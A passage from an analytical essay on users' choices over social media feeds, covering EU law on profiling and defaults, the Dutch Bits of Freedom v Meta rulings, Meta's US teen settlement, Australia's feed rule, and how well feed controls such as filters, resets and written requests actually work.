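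Even contextual advertising can depend on a profile when it appears in a personalised feed. If the app shows Lena a bread tutorial because it predicts that she likes baking, a flour advertisement beside it reaches her partly because of that prediction, even if the advertiser has no data about her. Someone who wants to keep her interests out of advertising might therefore have to refuse profiling in the feed too. In an open letter, Check My Ads (2026) warns that even a single session on a social network can reveal a lot through likes, comments and the time a person lingers on a post. Advertising that uses what Lena did in the last ten minutes is based on her behaviour, so it is no longer contextual.

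Meta's free alternative also interrupts people with "ad breaks". BEUC argues that these are not a direct consequence of missing data, because a company with less data can still let people browse without interruption. *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* suggests that the European Commission might accept them as a permitted reduction in quality. BEUC has the better argument. The breaks can help Meta recover money it loses when people refuse, so they work much like a fee, except that people lose time instead of money. Three ten-second breaks a day would add up to 15 minutes a month. According to meeting minutes from May 2025, the Commission was still investigating the breaks.

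### Charging for a feed without profiling

Now suppose Lena accepts targeted advertisements but refuses profiling in her feed, and the company offers her a feed without profiling for €5 a month. Meta's case does not directly settle whether the company may charge her.

The Commission's reasoning about conditions of access could easily be applied to content feeds, because it does not depend on advertising. Under that reasoning, if the personalised feed is free, the alternative must be free too. But this part of the DMA does not cover a feed ranked only on what Lena watches in the app. Where it does apply, the draft guidelines treat personalising content and personalising advertisements as separate purposes that need separate consent.

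Article 38 of the DSA does not mention price, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that a platform that charges for the non-profiling option has not provided it to people who can't afford it. The Court of Justice's remark about a fee under the GDPR is not limited to advertising, so a company that relies on consent might try to use it to justify charging people who refuse profiling in their feeds.

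The company would struggle to show that the fee was "necessary". A non-profiling feed can carry the same advertisements as a personalised one, and Lena has agreed to targeted advertisements, so the company loses money only if she watches less. Suppose her time in the app falls from 40 minutes a day to 25 and advertising revenue falls in proportion, from €4 a month to €2.50. A fee of €1.50 would make up the difference, but it would charge her for spending less time in the app, while a neighbour who cut his own viewing to 25 minutes because he took up running would pay nothing.

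Meta does not charge for every refusal that affects content. People can keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate without buying a subscription, and Meta then promises not to combine their data across the two. They lose features that need linked accounts, such as posting to both at once.

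## How the choice must be offered: defaults, access and persistence

A free, well-made alternative does little for Lena if she can't find it, or if the app has gone back to the personalised feed by the next morning. A usable opt-out has four properties:

- Lena can find it from the feed it affects, without already knowing that it exists.
- The app presents it neutrally, so neither answer is preselected, more prominent or described in warmer words.
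- It persists, meaning that the setting stays as she left it across sessions, pages and devices until she changes it.
- It is as easy to make as to reverse.

Two articles of the DSA contain most of the rules on how platforms must offer the choice. Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer more than one way of ordering content to let users select and change their preferred option at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ordering happens. A video feed control placed deep in the general account settings would fail this test, even if it worked.

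Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on particular practices, including giving one option more prominence and asking people again after they have chosen. The article doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR covers, so misleading requests for consent to data processing fall mainly under the GDPR.

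Neither article states outright that a choice must last or that switching must be equally easy in both directions. EDRi found, for example, that YouTube's history setting was easier to switch on than off. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but this applies only where the company relies on consent. A Dutch court had to work out what the DSA requires on persistence.

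### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Because a parliamentary election was due on 29 October, the organisation used summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly issue a provisional order. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* sets out the organisation's four complaints.

Bits of Freedom complained that the non-profiled feed was hard to find. According to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*, it was behind the Instagram logo in one app and in a separate menu in the other. Bits of Freedom also objected that the apps brought back the profiled feed at the start of every session and whenever a user moved to another section, and that users could not make a lasting choice. Finally, it argued that Meta penalised people who chose the non-profiled feed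 by giving them an interface without essential functions, such as direct access to private messages (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta was breaching Articles 27(3) and 38. It reasoned that choosing a non-profiling feed takes a deliberate act, and that moving from the home page to the videos does not deliberately reverse that choice. Meta therefore restored the profiled feed without a decision by the user.

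The court also found that making people choose "again and again" was incompatible with the wording of Article 27(3). In a passage that Fabbri quotes, it added that this "leads to choice fatigue" and so conflicts with Article 25. Choice fatigue means that people grow tired of making the same decision repeatedly and end up accepting whatever takes the least effort. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to refuse profiling about 3,650 times a year, while someone happy with profiling had to do nothing.

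The court ordered Meta to keep each user's choice when they moved between sections or closed and reopened the app or website. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the Reels short-video section of both services. The court cited Meta's own comments sections as a model, where people can tap "For you" or "Latest". The order does not mention devices, so it is less clear whether a choice made on a phone must also apply on a laptop. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

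Meta argued that any order should end with the election, because the case would no longer be urgent after the vote. It also said that the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months, and that the matter belonged with the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts. Fabbri takes the first two arguments together as a sign that Meta never intended to comply. That goes too far, since lawyers routinely offer alternative arguments. But if the court had accepted both, the order would have expired months before Meta finished the changes, and users would have seen no difference.

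Meta then asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) for more time, saying that the changes affected the core of its systems and required testing, privacy and security checks, and approval from Apple and Google. The court found that a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks, and it suspended enforcement until 31 December 2025. The election that had made the case urgent therefore took place before Meta had to change anything.

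Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although it had estimated that it would need at least six. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs. Bits of Freedom (2026) reported in February that most Dutch users could choose between Meta's profiled timeline and a chronological timeline of posts from the accounts they follow.

### What the appeal left undecided

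The appeal ruling of 10 March 2026 upheld the orders but gives only limited support to the lower court's reading of the DSA. Before the hearing, Meta withdrew the parts of its appeal that contested the breach, so the judges mainly considered urgency and penalties. Meta still disputes the breach and told Reuters that it would challenge the ruling in full proceedings. For now, the interpretation rests on one provisional judgment. Its reasoning is still persuasive, because a right to select an option means little if the company can change the user's selection.

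The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days and paid nothing more for further delay. It would reach the new limit after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

Bits of Freedom complained that the other feed in Instagram's iPhone app was too hard to find, because users reach it through a small downward arrow beside the words "For You". The court rejected this complaint, finding it plausible that people recognise the arrow as the sign of a drop-down menu. By contrast, few people would expect to find feed settings behind a company logo.

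The complaint about missing functions matters most for the no-degradation requirement, and neither court decided it. The lower court found that Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to its concerns, and Bits of Freedom did not properly challenge that finding or add a claim on appeal. A platform could therefore comply with both orders by offering a feed that was easy to find and stayed in place but had fewer functions. Losing direct access to messages looks avoidable, because an app can deliver a message without profiling the recipient.

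In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but will not re-examine the facts. It does not appear to have ruled by early December. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how Articles 27 and 38 are applied across the EU, while a win for Meta might let it restore the old design in the Netherlands. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* points out that people elsewhere in Europe have to wait in the meantime.

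### A feed option for American teenagers

In the United States, a similar option came out of a lawsuit against Meta. A coalition that included the California Attorney General accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading families about the risks. The trial began in a federal court in California on 18 August 2026. The two sides settled the following week, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement hours after they filed it.

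Meta's settlement resolves claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Press reports put its value at $17 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* gives a guaranteed minimum of $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion, with most of it spread over ten instalments. The settlement also limits how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram.

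Under its feed clauses, teenagers can have a chronological feed of the accounts they follow as their default. They must be able to reach this feed within three gestures, such as taps or swipes. Meta may not preselect an answer when it asks teenagers which feed they want, and it must prompt them about the choice every 90 days unless the prompt is disabled.

Inspectors can easily check the three-gesture limit, but meeting it does not show that people can find the option. A menu behind the Instagram logo could pass, since one tap might open it and another select the feed. The Dutch courts instead asked whether users would recognise the control. That test is less exact but closer to the problem, because a short route doesn't help someone who doesn't know where to tap. A regulator could limit the number of steps and also watch a sample of users try to find the setting without help.

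Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reported on 2 December that Instagram would later that month let users aged 13 to 17 limit their home feed, their Reels feed or both to accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise a teenager's account would be able to make this the default. Two days later, Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, reported that the option was available.

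According to Hutchinson, people who make the Following feed their default can still open the recommended one. This makes the choice easy to reverse, but it raises the question the Amsterdam court faced. If a teenager opens the recommended feed to look for one video, the app should still start with the Following feed the next day, because a single visit isn't a decision to change the default.

The case is harder when that teenager turns 18. Meta has to offer the option only to teenagers, so it might remove the setting then, even though only the user's age has changed. A fully persistent choice would last until the user changed it, even if Meta had no duty to offer the same choice to other adults.

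The American privacy organisation EPIC welcomes the settlement but objects to treating a chronological feed as the only alternative to a manipulative one. Its model law would limit the personal data that platforms can use to shape a feed. EPIC's criticism of the options is fair, because a teenager who wants recommendations based on topics she has picked would have to choose between two feeds she doesn't want, however neutrally Meta presented the choice.

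### Australia's rule for everyone with an account

Australia is going further by requiring platforms to put the choice to their users. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026 (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026). Most of the Act concerns preventing foreseeable harm online. Maximum penalties are 5% of a company's global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026).

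The Australian government explained the feed rule in September, when it published a draft of the law. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, social media platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. A rule for new accounts alone would miss nearly everyone who already uses these services. Australia bars children under 16 from having social media accounts, so platforms will be asking older teenagers and adults, whereas Meta's American settlement doesn't cover adults.

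Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) confirms that the law as passed requires this notification, with a choice between a feed of followed accounts and an algorithmic one. Malwarebytes' *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun* reports that under the draft, platforms would have to respect the choice unless the user changed it. That would amount to a rule on persistence, which Dutch users obtained only through a lawsuit.

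People disagree about whether the rule is opt-out or opt-in. Smalley describes it as a right to opt out of algorithmic feeds. Teach Us Consent, the group that campaigned for the change, considers it consistent with an opt-in approach. According to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media*, the government spoke of "user empowerment tools" that provide both options, and used neither label for its proposal.

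Whether the rule works as an opt-in or an opt-out depends on what happens to someone who dismisses the notification without answering. It works as an opt-out for that person if the personalised feed stays on, and as an opt-in if the platform switches to followed accounts. The platform could also block the feed until the person answers, which would leave no default. The government's description of a notification fits any of these designs.

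Ministers may settle such details later. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* discusses the proposal under the heading "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way", which suggests that the law firm expected much to depend on ministerial rules. The timing is also unclear, since Smalley's report on the vote gives no date from which platforms must start asking. The rule may not last, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the legislation if his party wins the 2028 election.

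### Why the default matters

In this invented example, Lena's app has 1,000 users. Of these, 250 would change a setting to get the personalised feed, and 150 would change one to get the followed-accounts feed. The other 600 keep whichever feed is the default. The last row assumes that if the 600 had to choose, they would split in the same proportions as the other 400.

| How the app offers the choice | Personalised feed | Followed accounts |
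|---|---|---|
| Opt-out (personalisation starts on) | 850 | 150 |
| Opt-in (personalisation starts off) | 250 | 750 |
| No default (everyone must answer) | 625 | 375 |

The same 1,000 people produce different figures under opt-out and opt-in, so neither figure would be good evidence of what people want. The company could truthfully announce that 85% of its users have the personalised feed under opt-out, and a campaigner could just as truthfully say that 75% do without it under opt-in.

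Experiments on other choices have found that defaults can have large effects. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had taken an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about future health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, compared with nearly all when they had to tick a box to avoid it. People may not notice a default, may not bother to change it, or may take it as a recommendation.

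Being contacted about a survey is a small matter, though, and people see their feed every day. Defaults could have a weaker effect on feeds, because someone who dislikes the default feed is constantly reminded to look for another. The effect could also be stronger, because people don't see the alternative.

Evidence from social media itself is limited. During the trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting the use of "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app, when very few of them used it. Such low use fits the idea that optional tools reach few people, but the claim was an accusation in court, and teenagers may have known about the feature and not wanted it. The European Commission also lacks good figures, and in August 2025 it sought outside experts to model, among other things, how often people switch to a non-profiling feed.

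### Opt-in or opt-out

The case for opt-in is strongest for the 600 people who never change the setting. Under opt-out, a company profiles them without knowing whether they would agree, and the GDPR does not accept their inaction as consent. The company also gains from every user who never finds the switch. Opt-in gives it a reason to explain personalisation well, since it gains nothing from people who don't understand the offer.

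Academics quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* also argue that "a toggle most people will never find is not a real control", and they want the safer setting to be the default. Even then, an opt-in rule for feeds would not stop platforms from monitoring users unless it also covered their data.

Supporters of opt-out can reply that most people may want recommendations. If nine in ten users would turn personalisation on, having it off by default would inconvenience nine users for every one it protects. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, expects many people to choose recommendations. In Nukta's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill*, she says that Australians find the algorithm enjoyable and useful, but that companies should offer the choice and respect it. American officials object more broadly. In comments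 on the Australian draft, they opposed "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems" as rigid rules on platform design.

A new user follows nobody, so a default feed containing only followed accounts would be an empty page, much like the one on YouTube's home page. The user would probably turn on personalisation just to see something, so the default would push people towards profiling. A company can avoid this by filling the page with popular posts or letting new users pick topics. The quality of the non-profiling feed therefore affects whether an opt-in choice is free.

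Asking everyone, as Australia plans to, avoids some of the drawbacks of both approaches. It takes each user a few seconds, and nobody has to search for a hidden setting. But people may answer in a hurry, so the wording has much of the influence a default would have. "Do you want a feed made for you?" and "May we use what you watch to decide what you see?" could describe the same feed, but would probably get different answers. A fair question would describe what each feed contains and what data it uses, with buttons of equal size.

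This seems the best rule for existing users, who have seen the personalised feed and can judge what they would be giving up. For people who don't answer, profiling should stay off, because ignoring a question isn't agreeing to it. Companies would object that they lose data from people who would not have minded, but they can ask those people properly, and they have far more ways to reach them than a user has to find an option that nobody mentions.

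In December 2026, Channel 4 News reported that the group Teach Us Consent was urging the UK government to let social media users opt in to recommendation algorithms. More than 15,000 people had pledged support for the group's Australian campaign. Former prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand back its British campaign, as do charities including Plan International UK and Movember. The group's founder, Chanel Contos, says the aim is to give people "choice over whether they actually had a recommendation feed or not".

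The campaign commissioned a survey of 1,966 British adults. About 90% were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health, and 88.5% about algorithms promoting misogynistic or hostile attitudes towards women and girls. Someone with these worries could still want the company to fix its recommendations without changing the default. The government replied that it was introducing a social media ban for under-16s to protect young people from harmful algorithms. The ban addresses the worry about younger children but gives no new choice to anyone aged 16 or over.

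### When a reminder wears people down

A choice that lasts indefinitely can also serve people badly. A reminder would help if Lena has forgotten that she turned personalisation off two years ago, or if the company has built a better alternative since. But the company could also use reminders to undermine persistence, by keeping her setting in place while asking her every day to reconsider it.

Suppose that each time the app asks Lena to turn personalisation back on, there is a 2% chance that she agrees by mistake or just to dismiss the message, and that the app stops asking once she agrees. Her chance of still having the feed she chose after n requests is 0.98ⁿ. If the app asks once a year, she has a 2% chance of losing that feed within a year. If it asks every 90 days, the chance is roughly 8%. If it asks every day, she has a 45% chance of losing it within a month.

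The 2% figure is invented, but any small chance of giving in adds up if the company keeps asking people who refuse and leaves everyone else alone. If it reminded both groups equally often, some people in each would switch by mistake. In the opt-out row of the table above, a 2% error rate would move 17 of the 850 people away from the personalised feed and only 3 of the 150 towards it. A company that sends reminders only to people who have refused is therefore probably trying to win them back.

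Under Article 5(2) of the DMA, a gatekeeper may not ask for consent to the same use of data more than once a year after a person has refused or withdrawn it. Meta's American settlement requires a prompt every 90 days, about four times as often, but it serves a different purpose. The DMA protects people who have already refused from repeated requests by a company that wants their consent, whereas the settlement mainly helps teenagers who still have the recommended feed and may never have considered another. The prompt is less useful to teenagers who have already chosen, and the option to disable it matters more to them.

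The content of a prompt matters as well as its frequency. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), commenting on the Amsterdam ruling, notes that companies may point people towards options they might have missed, provided the design doesn't materially distort or impair their ability to decide freely. A line in the settings reading "Your feed shows accounts you follow, newest first" does this without interrupting anyone. A full-screen message reading "You're missing out" each time Lena opens the app gives her no new information, and she has to deal with it before she can see her friends' posts.

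A company has better grounds for interrupting Lena when something has changed. If it adds a topic menu to the non-profiling feed, one message about it could be useful. A better model for the personalised feed is a weaker reason, because the company could always claim to have one. The company could mention that improvement in the settings, where she would see it if she looked, and leave her feed as she set it.

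## Choosing which kinds of content appear

The Dutch and American cases concern a choice between two whole feeds, but Lena may want something narrower. Suppose she likes her recommendations, except that she watched a few dieting videos in January and the app has shown her more ever since. Most large platforms now have controls for this, and they act on the ranking in four ways:

- A filter removes items that match a rule, such as a word in the caption.
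- A weight raises or lowers the scores of certain items, which moves them up or down the list.
- A reset deletes the history behind the scores.
- A written instruction goes to a language model, which translates it into a filter or a weight.

The table shows how each control affects five candidate videos for Lena's feed. The scores are invented, and the three videos she sees first are in bold. Her written instruction is "fewer diet videos, but keep the baking".

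| Video | Score now | Filter on "diet" | Dieting scores halved | After a reset | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | **1.10** | **1.10** | **1.10** | **0.90** | **1.10** |
| Crash-diet plan | **0.96** | removed | **0.48** | **0.85** | 0.48 |
| Bread tutorial | **0.82** | **0.82** | **0.82** | 0.50 | **0.82** |
| Low-calorie loaf | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.70** |
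| Choir concert | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.40 |

The filter removes the crash-diet plan however high its score. But it matches words, so it would miss a dieting video captioned "What I eat in a day". It can also remove too much. Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's settings, suggests that vegetarians could hide suggested posts with words such as "meat" and "steak". A filter that matched "meat" anywhere in a caption could also hide meat-free recipes.

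Halving the scores is gentler, and moves the crash-diet plan only from second place to third. It stays on Lena's first screen, so she might reasonably conclude that the control is broken. The low-calorie loaf video, which she would have liked, drops to last because the app also counts it as a dieting video.

The reset does worst here. Without Lena's history, the company has to use averages across all viewers. Crash diets are popular, so the video she wanted to remove stays in second place, while the bread tutorial disappears from her first screen. The effect of a reset also fades by design. Trattner (2026) explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that after a reset, Instagram starts personalising again from whatever the user does next.

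Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, propose a less drastic way to deal with old behaviour. Their mock-up of a video app lets users choose whether recommendations rely more on recent or long-term activity. Lena could use this setting to make January count for less without losing her baking recommendations. Nineteen people tried the mock-up and discussed it in interviews. The mock-up had no working recommender, so the study is evidence that people want such settings, but not of how well they would work.

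### How a written request reaches the ranking

Lena's instruction contains an exception, which is hard to express with a slider. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system built at Meta that handles requests of this kind. A language model reads what the user types, says or taps and updates a profile of her wishes. The system then scores each candidate for how well it fits that profile, with positive scores for things she wants and negative scores for things she doesn't. It deletes candidates whose fit is below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a blend of two scores:

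Final score = w × fit with the request + (1 − w) × predicted engagement

The company chooses w, which can greatly change the ranking. Suppose the crash-diet plan has a fit of −0.8, the other four videos have a fit of 0, and the scores in the table serve as predicted engagement. If w is 0.1, the plan scores 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.78, and the bread tutorial scores 0.74. The plan is still second, even though its fit score accurately reflects what Lena wants. If w is 0.3, the plan scores 0.43 and drops to fourth, below both baking videos. If the company also filters out everything with a fit below −0.5, the plan won't appear, whatever w is.

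Requests for more of something need an extra step. Raising the weight on choral music does nothing if the app has not retrieved any choir videos to rank. So when a user names a new interest, Meta's system searches for matching items and adds them to the candidates to be ranked.

Running a language model on every candidate item for every request would be slow. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a language model in advance to simulate whether users would approve of items, given various requests, and then training a smaller model to reproduce those judgments. When a real request arrives, the language model has to process only the request itself, and the result becomes one more term in the usual weighted sum.

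People may also write bad instructions. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, find that people who define their own feeds often don't foresee gaps and awkward cases. They propose interviewing users about such cases before building the feed. Lena, for example, might not have thought about the low-calorie loaf until someone asked.

The language model can also misread a good instruction. Meta's system extends each request to related interests, so "more baking" might bring in restaurant reviews. Lena could correct this more easily if she could see how the app had interpreted her words. *PILOT* (2025) describes an interface that turns an ordinary sentence into rules that the user can review. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of past instructions, each with "up" and "down" buttons for when the feed has changed too little or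 too much.

### What the platforms offer

Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels in December 2025 and had extended it to the main feed and the Explore page by June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes an AI-written list of the user's likely interests. Users can ask for more or less of a topic or add new ones, and some posts have a label, such as "From Running", naming the interest that led to them. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that users can't ask for fewer advertisements.

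Facebook's version dates from 13 October 2026 and also accepts requests in ordinary language. It covers the main feed and Reels. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that it may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". Meta promises in its announcement that recommendations will respond "in real time, adapting within the same session" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Trattner notes that Meta combines these requests with its existing signals, so they influence the ranking without overriding it.

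TikTok lets people adjust how much they see of broad topics, filter out keywords, mark a video "Not interested" or refresh the whole feed. It states that the topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. YouTube has "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" buttons, and lets people delete items from their watch history. X lets people mute words. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets people switch to feeds that other users have built, so someone who dislikes one ranking can replace it instead of adjusting it.

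Many of Meta's controls expire. Users can "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make a request in a public post addressed to "Dear Algo", and the request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta hasn't explained how it weighs these requests against other signals, or what happens when they expire. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook gives extra weight to an interest a user adds for a limited period.

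An expiry date on a content preference is fine if the user knows about it and wants it. Someone following an election, for example, may want more politics for three days. But Lena's dislike of dieting videos has no natural end, so she would have to keep restating it, much as Dutch Instagram users once had to keep choosing the same feed.

Word filters and typed requests don't need a viewing record, so people who refuse profiling need not lose them. "Your Algorithm" is harder to separate from profiling, because its list of topics comes from monitoring what people do in the app. A person who refused the monitoring would lose the list, but the company could still let her type in the topics herself.

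### Whether the controls work

A control is real only if using it makes a noticeable and lasting change to what appears. Users' impressions are a poor test of whether it does. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed, some that worked and some that acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

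The kind of evidence a developer offers therefore matters. Carroll and colleagues tested their system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging and reviewing films, who felt more in control and were more satisfied without engaging less. A placebo might have produced some of these effects. Their separate test on a public set of film ratings provides stronger evidence, because written requests changed the recommendations. Xu and colleagues report 98.85% accuracy for the part of Meta's system that determines whether a post fits a request. That figure measures how well the system interprets requests, and a small w could still leave the feed almost unchanged. They also report that, in experiments on live traffic, the system improved relevance and how users felt about the feed.

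Outside audits avoid the placebo problem by recording what appears. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the best-known one, *Does This Button Work?*, in 2022. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. Mozilla then counted how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. Compared with sending no feedback, the reductions were:

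| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

All four YouTube buttons had some effect, but even the most effective one left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. A person who saw ten unwanted videos a day and used "Not interested" would still have seen about nine, a difference few people would notice. YouTube may have changed its system since, so these figures are now mainly useful as a benchmark.

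Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. They ran the experiment five times for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting). An account first searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the others. The researchers then replayed the account's activity to create several accounts with the same history.

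Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others marked each video on the topic "Not interested". Both methods reduced unwanted content, and the "Not interested" button usually worked better. But TikTok hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many people may not know about it.

For the last 200 videos, some of the copies began watching the topic again. In many cases it came to dominate their feeds again, though less often for sports betting than for cooking and fitness. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse". It shows that the earlier requests to see less of a topic had no lasting effect once the copies resumed watching it. Accounts that kept marking videos "Not interested" could not have tested this, because they would have been repeating the request.

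Results like these date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Small differences in the chosen topics or the simulated users' behavior could also change the outcome. The researchers obtained the data TikTok held on their accounts, which suggested that the recommender may sometimes have ignored the accounts' deliberate actions. An audit that finds no effect might therefore only show that TikTok ignores certain automated accounts. This is less of a worry for Kaplan and colleagues, because their accounts' actions did change what the feed showed, but their results may not hold for other topics or later versions of the app.

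### When people watch what they asked not to see

Suppose Lena asks for fewer dieting videos, but a week later the feed shows her one and she watches it to the end. Her stated preference now conflicts with a behavioural signal.

In many systems, her viewing would gradually outweigh her setting, even if the app never changed it. The setting halves the score of dieting videos, so the crash-diet plan drops from 0.96 to 0.48. Suppose each dieting video she finishes raises the predicted score of the others by 30%. After two, the plan scores 0.96 × 1.3² ÷ 2 = 0.81, just below the bread tutorial. After a third, it scores 1.05, above the tutorial and close to the prank clip. The setting would still read "less dieting", but she would be seeing more of it than when she complained. Unlike a weight, a filter would keep its effect as the predicted scores rose, because it ignores them.

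The main argument for letting the user's instruction prevail is that behaviour is ambiguous. Trattner gives the example of someone who reads everything about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. People finish videos because they enjoy them, because they are frightened, or because they want to check whether something is true, and watch time doesn't reliably distinguish these reasons.

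Data from Kuaishou support this. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of viewing in 2022 by 7,601 users who had reported at least one video or marked it "Do not recommend". These users typically watched as much of the videos they flagged as of the ones they didn't. Watch time alone would not have shown that the flagged videos were unwanted.

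Habit is another reason. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* describes a common failure in which people keep engaging with low-quality content that is hard to resist, and the algorithm shows them more of it. Their instruction to the feed expresses a considered goal of changing that behaviour. Someone giving up gambling who watches a betting video at midnight hasn't withdrawn his request to stop seeing them, because he made it expecting to be tempted.

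There is also a good case for choosing content based on behaviour. People change their minds without updating their settings, and an instruction from two years ago may be a worse guide than last week's viewing. Like survey answers, requests may not match what people later choose, and companies have far fewer of them than clicks. Meta (2022) acknowledged this shortage of data when Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. TikTok used to tell people that the best way to shape their feed was "to simply use and enjoy the app".

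Meta's compromise in 2022 was to let users press buttons that raised or lowered the score of similar posts only "temporarily", as Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate* reported. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) notes that the buttons are now called "Interested" and "Not interested". A temporary effect limits the harm from an outdated request. It also means that when users' behaviour keeps conflicting with their requests, the feed eventually follows their behaviour, which suits a company that earns more when people keep watching.

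The arguments for relying on behaviour are strongest where the user has said nothing. Lena hasn't told the app whether she prefers sourdough to cake, so watching what she does is a reasonable way to find out. The arguments are much weaker for a subject she has deliberately ruled out, such as dieting. If the app keeps dieting videos away after she has changed her mind, she can still search for them or change the setting. If it wrongly brings them back, she sees what she asked to avoid and learns that asking doesn't work.

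Trattner similarly proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to what the user does later. For this to work, the app has to make clear which of the two it is offering, because a single "Not interested" button could mean "pause for a month", "show less often" or "never recommend".

European law doesn't yet require this. The DSA obliges platforms to explain the main ways users can influence their recommendations, but it doesn't specify how strong or lasting that influence must be. Trattner reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms protect children adequately.

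### A filter with a guarantee

Lena cannot tell from any of these controls how much unwanted content she will still see. De Toni and colleagues propose a filter that lets the user choose the largest share of unwanted videos she will accept. The provider then sets the filter so that the expected share stays at or below that level. The technique, called conformal risk control, works on top of any existing recommender without retraining it.

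Each candidate has a score, and the filter keeps only videos that score at least λ, the threshold. The loss for a list of recommendations is the share of videos that the user flags as unwanted, so a list of 20 with two flagged videos has a loss of 0.10. To choose λ, the provider takes n past cases where it knows what people flagged, called the calibration set, and calculates the average loss R̂(λ) that each possible threshold would have produced. It then uses the lowest threshold for which

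n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the level the user picked and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 because at worst every video in the list is unwanted. The lowest suitable threshold is best because it removes the fewest videos.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and Lena picks 0.10. The rule becomes 0.99 × R̂(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.10, so the observed average can be at most 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.091. The average losses in this table are invented:

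| Threshold λ | Average loss in the 99 cases | Left side of the rule | Meets the target of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.139 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.095 | 0.104 | No |
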